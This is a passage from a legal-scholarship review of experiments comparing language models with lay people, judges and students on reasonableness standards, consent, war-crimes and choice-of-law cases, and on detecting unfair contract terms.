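A model might do well on such a test by reproducing a textbook answer, or by inferring from the question which answer the experimenter wants. To make such inference harder, Arbel presented each case in a fresh session, so that the model could not compare versions. He looked mainly at whether a model's answers moved in the same direction as people's when a fact changed, because a rating of 6 from a model may not mean the same thing as a 6 from a person. He ran each study twice, once with the model in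 its default voice and once with instructions to play an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat.

In the negligence study, models answering as a person raised their rating by 9.7 points when the precaution went from uncommon to common, compared with 5.0 points for Jaeger's participants. They raised it by 4.4 points when the precaution was worth its cost, compared with 1.1 points for people. Custom affected the ratings more than cost did for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel finds this revealing because legal textbooks teach roughly the opposite, that common practice is only evidence of reasonable care and that costs and benefits should determine what is reasonable.

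The models ranked custom above cost, as people did, but gave it less relative weight. Custom outweighed cost by about 4.5 to 1 among people and by 2.2 to 1 among models told to play a person. By default, the models' answers moved 8.5 points for custom and 6.75 for cost, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. A judge who asked one of these models about a precaution without giving it a role would probably have got an answer closer to the textbook's than to a jury's. The difference between the two model ratios also suggests how much the instructions matter.

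Arbel offers two explanations for the extra sensitivity to cost. Models may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to count, or people may care about it slightly and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Jaeger's second experiment makes the second explanation less likely, since a much bigger difference in cost still had no effect. The models may also have seen the study, because Jaeger printed his invented cases in full, but models repeating his results should have ignored cost, and these did not.

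In the second study, the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers asked when a lie destroys consent. In her scenario, a customer buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other the clerk lies about the points. People said that the lie about the points mattered more to the customer (6.3 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), yet they thought the customer had consented more in that version (4.7 against 3.7). Legal doctrine would suggest that a lie damages consent more when it matters more to the customer.

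Seven of the eight models rated the lie about the points as mattering more. Seven also rated consent higher in that version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no real difference. But all the models rated consent far lower than people did, averaging 2.4 for the lie about the points and 2.1 for the lie about the item. The gap between these averages was about a third of the human gap. Arbel speculates that the later training developers use to make models safe and polite also makes them less likely to say that someone who was lied to consented.

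The third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, bears most closely on the general clauses on contract terms. In its scenario, a company promises a customer, aloud and in a flyer, that there are no fees, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 for every payment. Participants rated how far the customer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Their ratings were highest for enforcement, middling for consent and lowest for fairness, and all eight models produced the same order.

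The legally trained people in the original study used the same order too, so that result doesn't show which group the models resembled more. Arbel therefore measured how far the models' average ratings were from those of each group. Five of the eight models were closer to lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained, which is roughly the split expected by chance. The models rated the fee clearly less fair than lay people did.

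Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at estimating how much it matters. That ability could help a lawyer decide whether to stress an industry custom or a cheap precaution. It helps less in a close case, where every relevant consideration may already be known and the verdict depends on how much weight each one gets.

### Twenty-five questions for 26 models

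Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, directly compared numerical answers from people and models. They used 25 questions about legally relevant quantities, 13 of them Tobia's, and recruited 500 people. About half the people gave the reasonable amount for each question, and the others gave the ideal amount. The researchers then asked 26 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, for the reasonable amounts. Each model answered every question 20 times, for a total of 520 answers per question before the researchers removed unusable and extreme ones.

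They compared the two sets of answers with three statistical tests. One of these, the Brown–Forsythe test, tests whether people disagree among themselves more or less than the models do. The difference was significant on 20 of the 25 questions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole pattern of answers. It measures the largest gap, at any number, between the share of people and the share of model answers at or below that number. On the hourly fee that a charity should pay its lawyers, the gap reached 75 percentage points. The patterns differed significantly on 23 questions.

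The Brunner–Munzel test checks whether the model or the humans tend to give higher numbers. It estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human answer, counting a tie as half, so 50 per cent means that neither tends to give higher numbers. The estimate differed significantly from 50 per cent on 19 questions.

On 16 questions, people and models differed on all three tests. Only two questions showed no difference on any test: how many weeks a building project may overrun, and how many inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before someone reports them.

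With over 200 human answers and around 500 model answers to most questions, the tests behind these counts can detect differences too small to matter to a court. They also treat 20 answers from one model as answers from 20 separate respondents, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

### Landlord's notice, and the disagreement that disappears

One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. Almost all the model answers were 24. Human answers varied more, and the test results allow a rough reconstruction of them. The largest gap between the two patterns was 44 percentage points, and a random model answer beat a random human one 32 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If every model answer had been exactly 24, then about 44 per cent of people must have wanted longer notice, about 48 per cent must have said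 24 hours too, and about 8 per cent must have accepted less. (The 8 per cent plus half of the 48 gives the 32.)

The models gave the most common human answer but did not reflect the views of the large minority who thought a day's notice was too short. Patel and colleagues say that the models treat a standard as if it were a rule. The 24-hour figure may come from a real rule, since California, for example, presumes by statute that 24 hours is reasonable notice. That casts some doubt on the researchers' view that the answers to such questions are unlikely to be in the training data.

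Still, the question included no facts that could affect what counts as reasonable. A burst pipe might justify an hour's notice, and a routine inspection while the tenant is recovering from surgery might call for a week. To find out whether a model has really turned the standard into a rule, researchers would have to add facts like these and see whether the answer changes. Giving the same answer to the same bare question is not obviously a fault, and most litigants would prefer it in a judge. But a judge who consults the models learns nothing about how divided people are, which matters when the legal test is whether any reasonable person could disagree.

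The models also clustered at 5 per cent for the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety, at $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park and at 12 months for a ban on working for a competitor. Patel and colleagues report the typical distance of an answer from the median for 22 of the questions. By that measure, the models varied less than people on 13 questions, equally on 4 and more on 5. The researchers suspect that the models give similar answers because developers train them on overlapping web text with similar methods. If so, consulting five models instead of one would not reproduce the disagreement found among people.

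### Detention, and who the answers favour

People and models differed most on how many days the government may detain an immigrant to remove them from the country. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models, and a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human one 94 per cent of the time. The models' answers also varied more on this question, typically falling 60 days from their own median, compared with 8 days for people.

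For many of the models, the figure of 90 may come from American immigration law, which generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order. People instead gave their own sense of what is tolerable. The instructions had told everyone to imagine a legal setting and a legal purpose, so it is hard to say that the models' answers missed the question. But a model that repeated the statutory period would not help a court judge whether detention had gone on unreasonably long.

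Patel and colleagues see the detention answers as part of a tendency to favour the government. The models' answers also allowed longer traffic stops, longer warrantless GPS tracking of suspects and longer waits before criminal trials than people's answers did. They seemed to favour companies too, giving lower figures than people did for spending on safety and for the chance that a polluter would pollute again, and allowing longer bans on working for competitors (a median of 12 months, against 6 for people).

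The evidence for both leanings is weak. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and other examples point the opposite way. The models gave lower figures than people did for the reasonable fee a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate, the reasonable number of data breaches at a technology company and the reasonable size of a builder's cost overrun. The pollution answer is also ambiguous, because a low "reasonable" likelihood of polluting again could be either a favourable prediction about the company or a stricter standard for it.

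A similarity score, with a maximum of 1, measured how closely each demographic group's 25 answers, taken together, matched the models' answers. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.706 and people without one scored 0.687. The models' answers were also closer to those of white people than of others, of people aged 45 and over than of younger people, and of men than of women.

All four differences were statistically significant, but the researchers calculated them from thousands of simulated draws, which can make almost any difference significant. The differences ranged from 0.10 standard deviations for gender to 0.25 for education, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The human groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions. Small differences could still matter if courts relied widely on such answers, but this study gives little reason to think that the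 models' answers reflect one group's views substantially more than another's.

### Whether the match is "fairly good"

Patel and colleagues still conclude that the models do fairly well. They point out that "reasonable" is vague, that there is no correct answer to check against, and that most of the significant differences were moderate. The models' answers differed almost completely from people's on only a few questions. They also say that neither the models' mean nor their median was "wildly divergent" from the human response on any question, but this is hard to accept when one median is nine times the other.

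It is fairer to compare the models with how far an ordinary person is from the human median, since nobody would call a juror unreasonable for being a typical distance from it. The study gives the figures for six of the seven questions that the researchers used to illustrate the two leanings, so these questions are among the less favourable cases for the models.

| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Gap | Typical person's distance from the human median |
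|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| GPS tracking without a warrant (weeks) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a polluter pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Profits spent on extra car safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Detention before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 80 | 8 |

On the first three questions, the median model answer was no further from the human median than a typical person's answer. On the next two, it was one and a half times and twice as far, and on the detention question it was ten times as far. "Fairly good" seems right for most of the 25 questions, but the models did badly on detention, which concerned somebody's liberty. A court could not have known in advance which question they would get wrong.

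The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may do better or worse. A more capable model would not necessarily be closer to lay opinion, since a model that knows more law might recall more statutory periods.

### Whether the average answer is the reasonable one

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, argue for using models as evidence of what most people believe. Courts already rely on majority views when they apply terms such as "reasonable care" and "ordinary meaning", but often have no good way to find out what those views are. Surveys and expert witnesses are expensive, and their results can be out of date or inconsistent. Models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. Computer scientists usually regard this as a bias, but Hacohen and Elkin-Koren propose that courts use it as a signal of majority views.

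They illustrate the tendency with an image generator that they and colleagues trained on 10,000 pictures, each showing either two circles or ten. When they asked it for 1,000 new pictures, it produced some with other numbers of circles but strongly favoured two and ten. The experiment works because the researchers knew exactly what was in the data. Nobody has a similar count of the opinions in a language model's training text, and the views people write about most are not always the ones most people hold. Later training also changes the answers, as Arbel suspects it did with consent. A court would therefore need surveys to check whether a model's answers match what lay people think, at least for the kind of question before it.

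Even a perfect signal would settle a case only on the statistical reading of "reasonable", which has many critics. Tobia quotes the legal scholar Peter Westen's objection that "Average is not the same as right or appropriate." If most people are careless in some way, or share a racist belief, the statistical reading seems to excuse them. English lawyers traditionally describe the reasonable person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. In a 2014 UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Reed wrote that it would be misconceived to call real passengers as witnesses to how they would have acted, because the court applies a legal standard and evidence of what passengers do is "beside the point".

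These objections count most strongly against using common conduct as the test. The studies of models mostly measured what people judge to be reasonable instead, and such judgments already include a view about what others ought to do. Jaeger's jurors often condemned defendants who had done what nearly everybody does. A model that reproduced the jurors' verdicts would therefore also reproduce some of their criticism of common practice. But the worry about shared prejudice applies to surveys of opinions as much as to surveys of habits.

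Hacohen and Elkin-Koren largely accept this. They write that the signals are not definitive, and that in negligence cases common practice informs the decision without settling it. How much weight common practice deserves depends on the court's view of the law. A judge who cares most about efficiency will discount a wasteful custom, while one who cares more about fairness or social cohesion may defer to it.

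Arbel sorts legal standards by how much they depend on lay opinion. Some involve a factual question, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and a good estimate of what consumers think mostly answers it. Others are deliberately normative, such as constitutional limits on police searches, which may protect people from what the majority would tolerate. Negligence, consent and contract interpretation combine both, and Arbel would use a model for the facts about lay opinion and leave the evaluation to the judge. He also thinks a judge who departs from lay opinion should say so rather than write that "no reasonable person" could disagree.

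On the hybrid view, matching the usual answer is a useful part of applying the clause, but somebody still has to decide when that answer is wrong. It also matters which lay opinion a court takes from a model, as the hidden $2.99 fee shows. People think the fee is unfair and doubt that the customer really agreed to it. Those opinions are relevant to whether the customer had a meaningful choice, which Judge Wright treated as part of unconscionability in *Williams*. But lay people also expected a court to enforce the fee, more so than the legally trained did, and the models' forecasts were close to theirs. A judge who treated that expectation as a reason to enforce the fee would hold customers to a term because they had already given up hope of challenging it.

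## Experiments that give models a case first given to judges

A model that predicts lay opinion perfectly could still be a poor judge, because courts treat lay opinion as evidence at most. A more direct test is to give a model a case file that judges have already decided in an experiment. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have done this twice, using experiments that other researchers designed to find out whether judges are formalists or realists. Formalists decide by the legal materials alone, while realists also consider fairness, policy or sympathy and may depart from the law because of them.

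### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes because he supported an army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution also had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

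Spamann and Klöhn varied two things. Some judges received an earlier decision that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, and the rest received one that did require it, which pointed towards reversal. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. (A judge could perhaps treat remorse as evidence about intent, but no judge gave that reason.)

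In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they started. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words long, too many for GPT-4o to process at once, so they first had the model summarise the judgment and the precedent. They then gave it each of the four versions of the case 25 times. They also had results from Spamann and Klöhn (2024), who had given the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

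| Defendant | Precedent points to | Upheld by GPT-4o | Upheld by students | Upheld by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Conviction | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unrepentant | Conviction | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Unrepentant | Reversal | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76 per cent when it did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The students showed the same pattern, though precedent affected their decisions somewhat more. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant.

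Most of the evidence that the judges were realists comes from the first row. In the other three versions, they upheld the conviction at least 83 per cent of the time. They also upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it went against him, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. With only about eight judges per version, this could easily be chance. The judges' indifference to precedent looks better supported, because in *Judges in the Lab*, a later experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, the effect of precedent was barely detectable and probably smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

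The written reasons do not show any of this. Nobody in the three groups cited sympathy, not even the judges whose decisions seemed to depend on it. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its opinions, compared with 61 per cent for judges and 63 per cent for students. It never mentioned policy, but 63 per cent of the students did, so the students were more formalist in their decisions than in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own ruling, while Posner and Saran found no such contradiction in GPT-4o's opinions.

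### Attempts to get a less formalist decision

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too, sympathy still had no effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared. In some opinions, the model acknowledged the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse for his crimes. Telling the model to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment did not help either.

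In another attempt, Posner and Saran used Lon Fuller's 1949 story of trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their party. Five fictional judges disagree about the explorers' case because they hold different legal philosophies. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. Posner and Saran then told the model to adopt each philosophy and decide the version with the remorseful defendant and a precedent against him. It upheld the conviction every time, even with the philosophies of the two judges it had predicted would reverse. When they asked for a legal realist's approach, the opinion cited the realities of modern warfare only to justify the existing precedent.

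The defendant's character made a significant difference under only one prompt, in which Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar would. By their own description, the model was then more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did, although they say the result brought the model closer to the judges. They had written in the abstract of their 2025 working paper that they had "no success" in making the model act more like a human judge, and that still seems right.

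They also repeated the experiment with other models and randomness settings. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by about 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60. The two exceptions were both with GPT-4.1. At one setting its rates were only 7 points from the judges', and at the other it upheld more convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal.

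Some of the newer models did show a sympathy effect, though in one instance it was reversed. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle hints about the defendant because it worked from summaries. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the materials, which says that the hints appeared only in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, and that GPT-4o received those in full.

The war crimes appeal was about one element of a criminal offence, not a general clause. The same researchers' second experiment is closer to the subject because it compares a rule with a standard.

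### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary dispute. A woman is badly injured in a crash while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

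Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case, each with two options, which is why researchers call the design 2×2×2:

- **The court's location.** A court in Wyoming follows a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a standard, under which it has to decide which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law.
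- **The accident's location.** Either the crash happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- **Sympathy.** The materials made either the injured woman or the driver the more appealing person, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

For each of the eight versions, they treated one answer as legally correct. In South Dakota, they considered the correct answer to be the law of the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident.

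Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the original materials word for word and ran each version 25 times. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5, so the table combines the versions that differ only in sympathy.

| Court | Accident | Shared home | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, with cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
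| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, with cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 gave the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 per cent. They gave it 77 per cent of the time under the rule and 46 per cent under the standard, but the figure for the rule comes from only 13 judges. Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" in a 2021 draft that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but "at best weak evidence" in the published abstract.

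The supposedly correct answer had no visible influence on the judges who applied the standard. They chose Nebraska law in 16 of the 25 cases where the standard pointed to Nebraska, and in 17 of the 23 where it pointed to Kansas.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75, all well above the judges. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50. Like the judges, three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) were more accurate under the rule than under the standard.

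GPT-5 probably did not recognise the experiment. When Posner and Saran asked where the materials came from, GPT-5 could not identify the source and several times credited them to the wrong scholar. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part, but GPT-5 followed the materials and treated the cap as valid.

### One version worked through

Suppose the crash happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska. In Wyoming, only the place of the crash matters, so Kansas law applies and the injured woman receives $250,000. A judge who finds this harsh has little room to avoid it, although two of the five judges in this position did so by invoking a public policy exception.

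A South Dakota court has to consider where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them is centred. The first two point to Kansas and the last two to Nebraska. The standard comes from an influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*. According to an official comment on it, a state where both parties live is "likely" to be the most significant one when damages are in dispute. The South Dakota Supreme Court had adopted that comment, and both of its decisions in the file applied the law of the parties' shared home state. On this reading, Nebraska law applies and she receives $750,000.

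GPT-5's opinion in this version followed these steps. It cited the comment and both decisions, distinguished a Hawaiian case that supported the opposite result, and explained that the driver's move to South Dakota after the accident made no difference.

Nine of the 25 judges chose Kansas law instead. One of them reasoned that the friends had no special relationship such as marriage, that they had rented the car in Kansas, and that the woman had received all her treatment there. The judge thought the shared home in Nebraska "trivial" by comparison. Posner and Saran quote this opinion to show that a judge could reasonably weigh the connections differently. It is an imperfect example, because the judge also supposed that the driver might have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison, and the appendix to *Silicon Formalism* lists that remark among the judges' factual errors.

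### What the perfect score measures

GPT-5 can score 100 per cent under the standard only because Klerman and Spamann decided in advance that the standard has one right answer. They argued that in South Dakota's case law, the parties' shared home had "morphed into a rule", even though the Restatement's open wording leaves some "wiggle room". This is an example of concretisation. GPT-5 therefore showed that it could read a file containing a vague standard, a comment and two precedents, and find the settled reading. This is part of a judge's work, and the judges did it badly. But it is close to applying a rule, and the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle cases where the courts have not settled the reading, as in *Williams* in 1965.

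Posner and Saran themselves doubt the assumption. They think the Restatement and the cases in the file permit other outcomes, and they are not sure that a South Dakota court would be wrong to apply the law of the place of the accident. The judges' score depends heavily on the assumption. If every South Dakota ruling was permissible, only the three departures from Wyoming's rule were errors, and the judges were right in 58 of 61 cases, or 95 per cent.

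That is too generous, because in 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that departed from the designated answer, the judge made a plain mistake by writing that the friends lived in different states. They did by the time of the trial, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. If those 14 rulings are counted as wrong and the other 12 are accepted, the judges score 44 out of 61, or 72 per cent. So the gap between GPT-5 and the judges is probably real, but smaller than the difference between 100 and 52 per cent.

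A high score under the standard can be weak evidence that a model followed the law. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home in every run, in both states, so it scored 100 per cent in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming. If Posner and Saran had tested only the standard, GPT-4.1 would have looked as good as GPT-5. The better evidence that GPT-5 followed the law is that its answers changed when the court moved from one state to the other.

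The two states' laws also differ in substance, as both research teams acknowledge. Wyoming's rule favours the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard favours the law of the shared home. Judges who thought the law of the place of the accident should apply would therefore appear to follow the law in Wyoming and depart from it in South Dakota, even if the difference between rules and standards did not affect their decisions. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi 2023), a blog post that reproduces Klerman and Spamann's own summary, offers some evidence of this, reporting that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule. A model biased towards the law of the shared home would appear to follow the law more often under the standard, as GPT-4.1 did. A cleaner design would add two imaginary states, one with a rule that favours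 the shared home and one with a standard whose precedents favour the place of the accident.

GPT-5's uniform answers also don't show whether it can use discretion, because a judge who considered the case easy would decide it the same way a hundred times. But models can give nearly uniform answers even to questions on which lawyers disagree, such as whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In an experiment reported in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, GPT-5 advised breach 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time.

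Researchers could test discretion by weakening the tie to Nebraska in stages. In successive versions of the case, the woman might have moved there a year, a month and then a week before the crash, with more of her life taking place in Kansas each time. At some point, most lawyers would presumably stop treating Nebraska as the state with the most significant relationship. If a model kept applying Nebraska law however thin the connection became, it would be treating the standard as a rule. If it switched at a sensible point and could defend the choice, that would be much better evidence of discretion than 200 correct answers.

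### Why the models were so formalist

Posner's preferred explanation is that models learn the "official story" of judging. Judges write opinions as though the law dictated the result, and many textbooks describe judging the same way, so models trained on these texts learn judges' stated reasons but not their motives. For example, anyone who read only the war crimes judges' opinions would conclude that the defendant's remorse had played no part in their decisions. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner called the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they reach them the "paradox of the official story".

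The explanation fits GPT-4o's realist opinion, which used policy only to defend the precedent, but it fits some other results less well. All 21 of GPT-4o's errors in the car accident case were in the South Dakota version where the standard pointed to the Kansas cap, and seven of those opinions cited the lack of a cap in Nebraska as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned the cap, so a realist consideration was more explicit in GPT-4o's reasoning than in the judges'. Posner and Saran suggest that the training data may also contain a widespread view that caps are unjust. That may be so, but if training data can explain both formalism and departures from it, the explanation does not predict much.

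They also consider the later training in which developers shape a model's behaviour, which may include something like a guardrail for the rule of law. When they asked a GPT model to play an unethical judge, it eventually did, but surrounded the opinion with disclaimers. If this training is the main cause, a developer could presumably change it, whereas the official story appears in most writing about law.

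In the war crimes case, GPT-4o upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent pointed to reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned that appeal courts usually affirm. Following that pattern would not be formalism, but it may partly explain the model's decisions.

A large part of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 probably comes from reading the law more accurately. In 12 of its 21 errors, GPT-4o was wrong about when the parties' home states counted, the same mistake that 9 of the 17 judges made. A model that stops making this mistake will look more formalist in the results, even though only its reading of the law has improved.

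Training a model on what judges decided, instead of what they wrote, could help separate these explanations. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a related design, with specialist models trained on individual judges' decisions and a general model trained on those of many judges. If such models responded to a defendant's remorse and ordinary models did not, the official-story explanation would be much more convincing. Posner and Saran did not train a model. One of their reasons was that published opinions never mention sympathy, so a model could hardly learn from them to consider it.

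### Error or justice

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the war crimes result as evidence of either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". The car accident case provides more evidence for choosing between these explanations, because the judges' rulings in it had a downside.

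The best evidence that the judges showed wisdom is how seldom they applied the cap on damages. If all 61 had given the designated answers, 46 per cent would have applied it, but only 31 per cent did. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges had read a gruesome account of the woman's injuries and thought it unjust to take away two thirds of her award. That would be a respectable view, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, including the one in Kansas, which did so within about two years of the experiment. On this account, South Dakota's standard gave the judges a legal justification for a fair result, or perhaps even required it.

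But 10 of the 29 departures from the designated answer imposed a cap that the law did not require, which a wish to compensate the victim cannot explain. The confusion about where the friends lived accounts for many departures in both directions. Some judges who wanted full compensation may still have accepted a convenient mistake without checking it, and their opinions would look the same as those of judges who simply misread the file. Researchers could test this by changing the size of the cap. If more judges avoided a cap of $50,000 than one of $700,000, they were probably responding to the injustice. If the rate stayed the same, carelessness would be the more likely cause.

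The judges may also have followed the law less closely in the experiment than they do in court. They had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult. According to the published summary of the experiment by Klerman and Spamann, they also faced no outside pressures such as appeals and public scrutiny, which may be much of the reason judges follow the law.

Posner's main argument against the models is that they decide like students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. Posner and Saran reason that if GPT-4o judged better than the professionals, the students must have done so too, which they find implausible. But students might well be better at following a precedent in a one-hour, exam-like exercise and worse at most of the other things judges do, such as managing a trial or assessing a witness. GPT-4o's resemblance to the students shows that it lacked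 whatever made the judges depart from the precedent, but not that the departures were good.

For general clauses, the more serious worry is that a sympathetic fact can be irrelevant in one case and legal evidence in another. A sound judge had to set aside the defendant's good works in the war crimes appeal, but the buyer's education and bargaining power were part of the legal test in *Williams*. GPT-4o did not change its result even when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy. A model that resisted sympathy in the same way in an unconscionability case might dismiss the buyer's poverty as irrelevant, and so leave out much of what the court must weigh under the clause.

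## Tests on unfair and unconscionable contract terms

In most tests of models on unfair contract terms, researchers give a model a single clause, usually from a website's terms of service, and ask whether it is unfair, without telling it anything about the buyer. They score the answers against a label for each clause, so the value of the test depends heavily on who supplied the labels and on what basis.

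### Where the labels come from

Court rulings are the most authoritative labels, but there are few of them. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) mentions only a few dozen judgments by the EU's Court of Justice on unfair terms. Regulators have sometimes helped. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Polish dataset of abusive clauses that researchers created with the Office of Competition and Consumer Protection. But the labels usually come from annotators, who read the clauses and mark them according to agreed criteria.

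CLAUDETTE, which predates today's chatbots, is the usual starting point. For CLAUDETTE, Lippi and colleagues collected the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Facebook, Spotify and Uber. They looked for eight types of clause, such as limits on liability, compulsory arbitration and the provider's right to change the contract. They then graded each clause they found as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair under Directive 93/13/EEC.

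Some of these grades rest on court rulings. Lippi and colleagues graded a clause that made consumers sue far from home "clearly unfair" because of Court of Justice case law. They gave the same grade to a clause that excluded liability for physical injury because of the Directive's annex. But they always graded a provider's right to change the terms "potentially unfair", because the Court had not yet ruled on such a clause. The difference between the two grades therefore sometimes depends on whether the Court has ruled, which a reader cannot tell from the clause itself.

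For their main test they merged the two unfair grades, which covered 1,032 of 9,414 sentences. They trained several older kinds of classifier on most of the contracts, tested them on one they had held back, and repeated this until they had tested every contract. They measured precision $P$, the share of flagged sentences that the annotators had also marked unfair, and recall $R$, the share of unfair sentences that the classifier found. The usual summary of the two is

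$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best combination of classifiers scored 81 per cent. Vocabulary was more useful than grammar, and the most informative word pairs included "sole discretion", "any time" and "we may".

Lippi and colleagues divided a consumer lawyer's work into finding contracts, picking out suspicious clauses, assessing those clauses and preparing a case. They wanted to automate only the second step and did not claim that their system judged fairness. *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023) reports that later researchers added written legal rationales, partly so that CLAUDETTE could output reasons for its results.

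### Trained and prompted models

Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, used the CLAUDETTE labels to compare models that they had fine-tuned on labelled clauses with models that received only an instruction listing the main types of unfair term. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 89 per cent after fine-tuning. Among the prompted models, o3-mini did best with 58 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 44. (OpenAI has since replaced both.)

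This looks like a decisive win for training, but the comparison is unfair to the prompted models. Juttu and colleagues write that they used the same test set throughout, yet their scores imply that about half the clauses in BERT's test were unfair, compared with 11 per cent in the other. When unfair clauses are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct hits, and $F_1$ falls. The published figures allow a rough correction:

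| Model | Published $F_1$ | $F_1$ if half the clauses are unfair | $F_1$ if 11% are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 89 | 89 | 63 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 58 | 88 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 44 | 83 | 44 |

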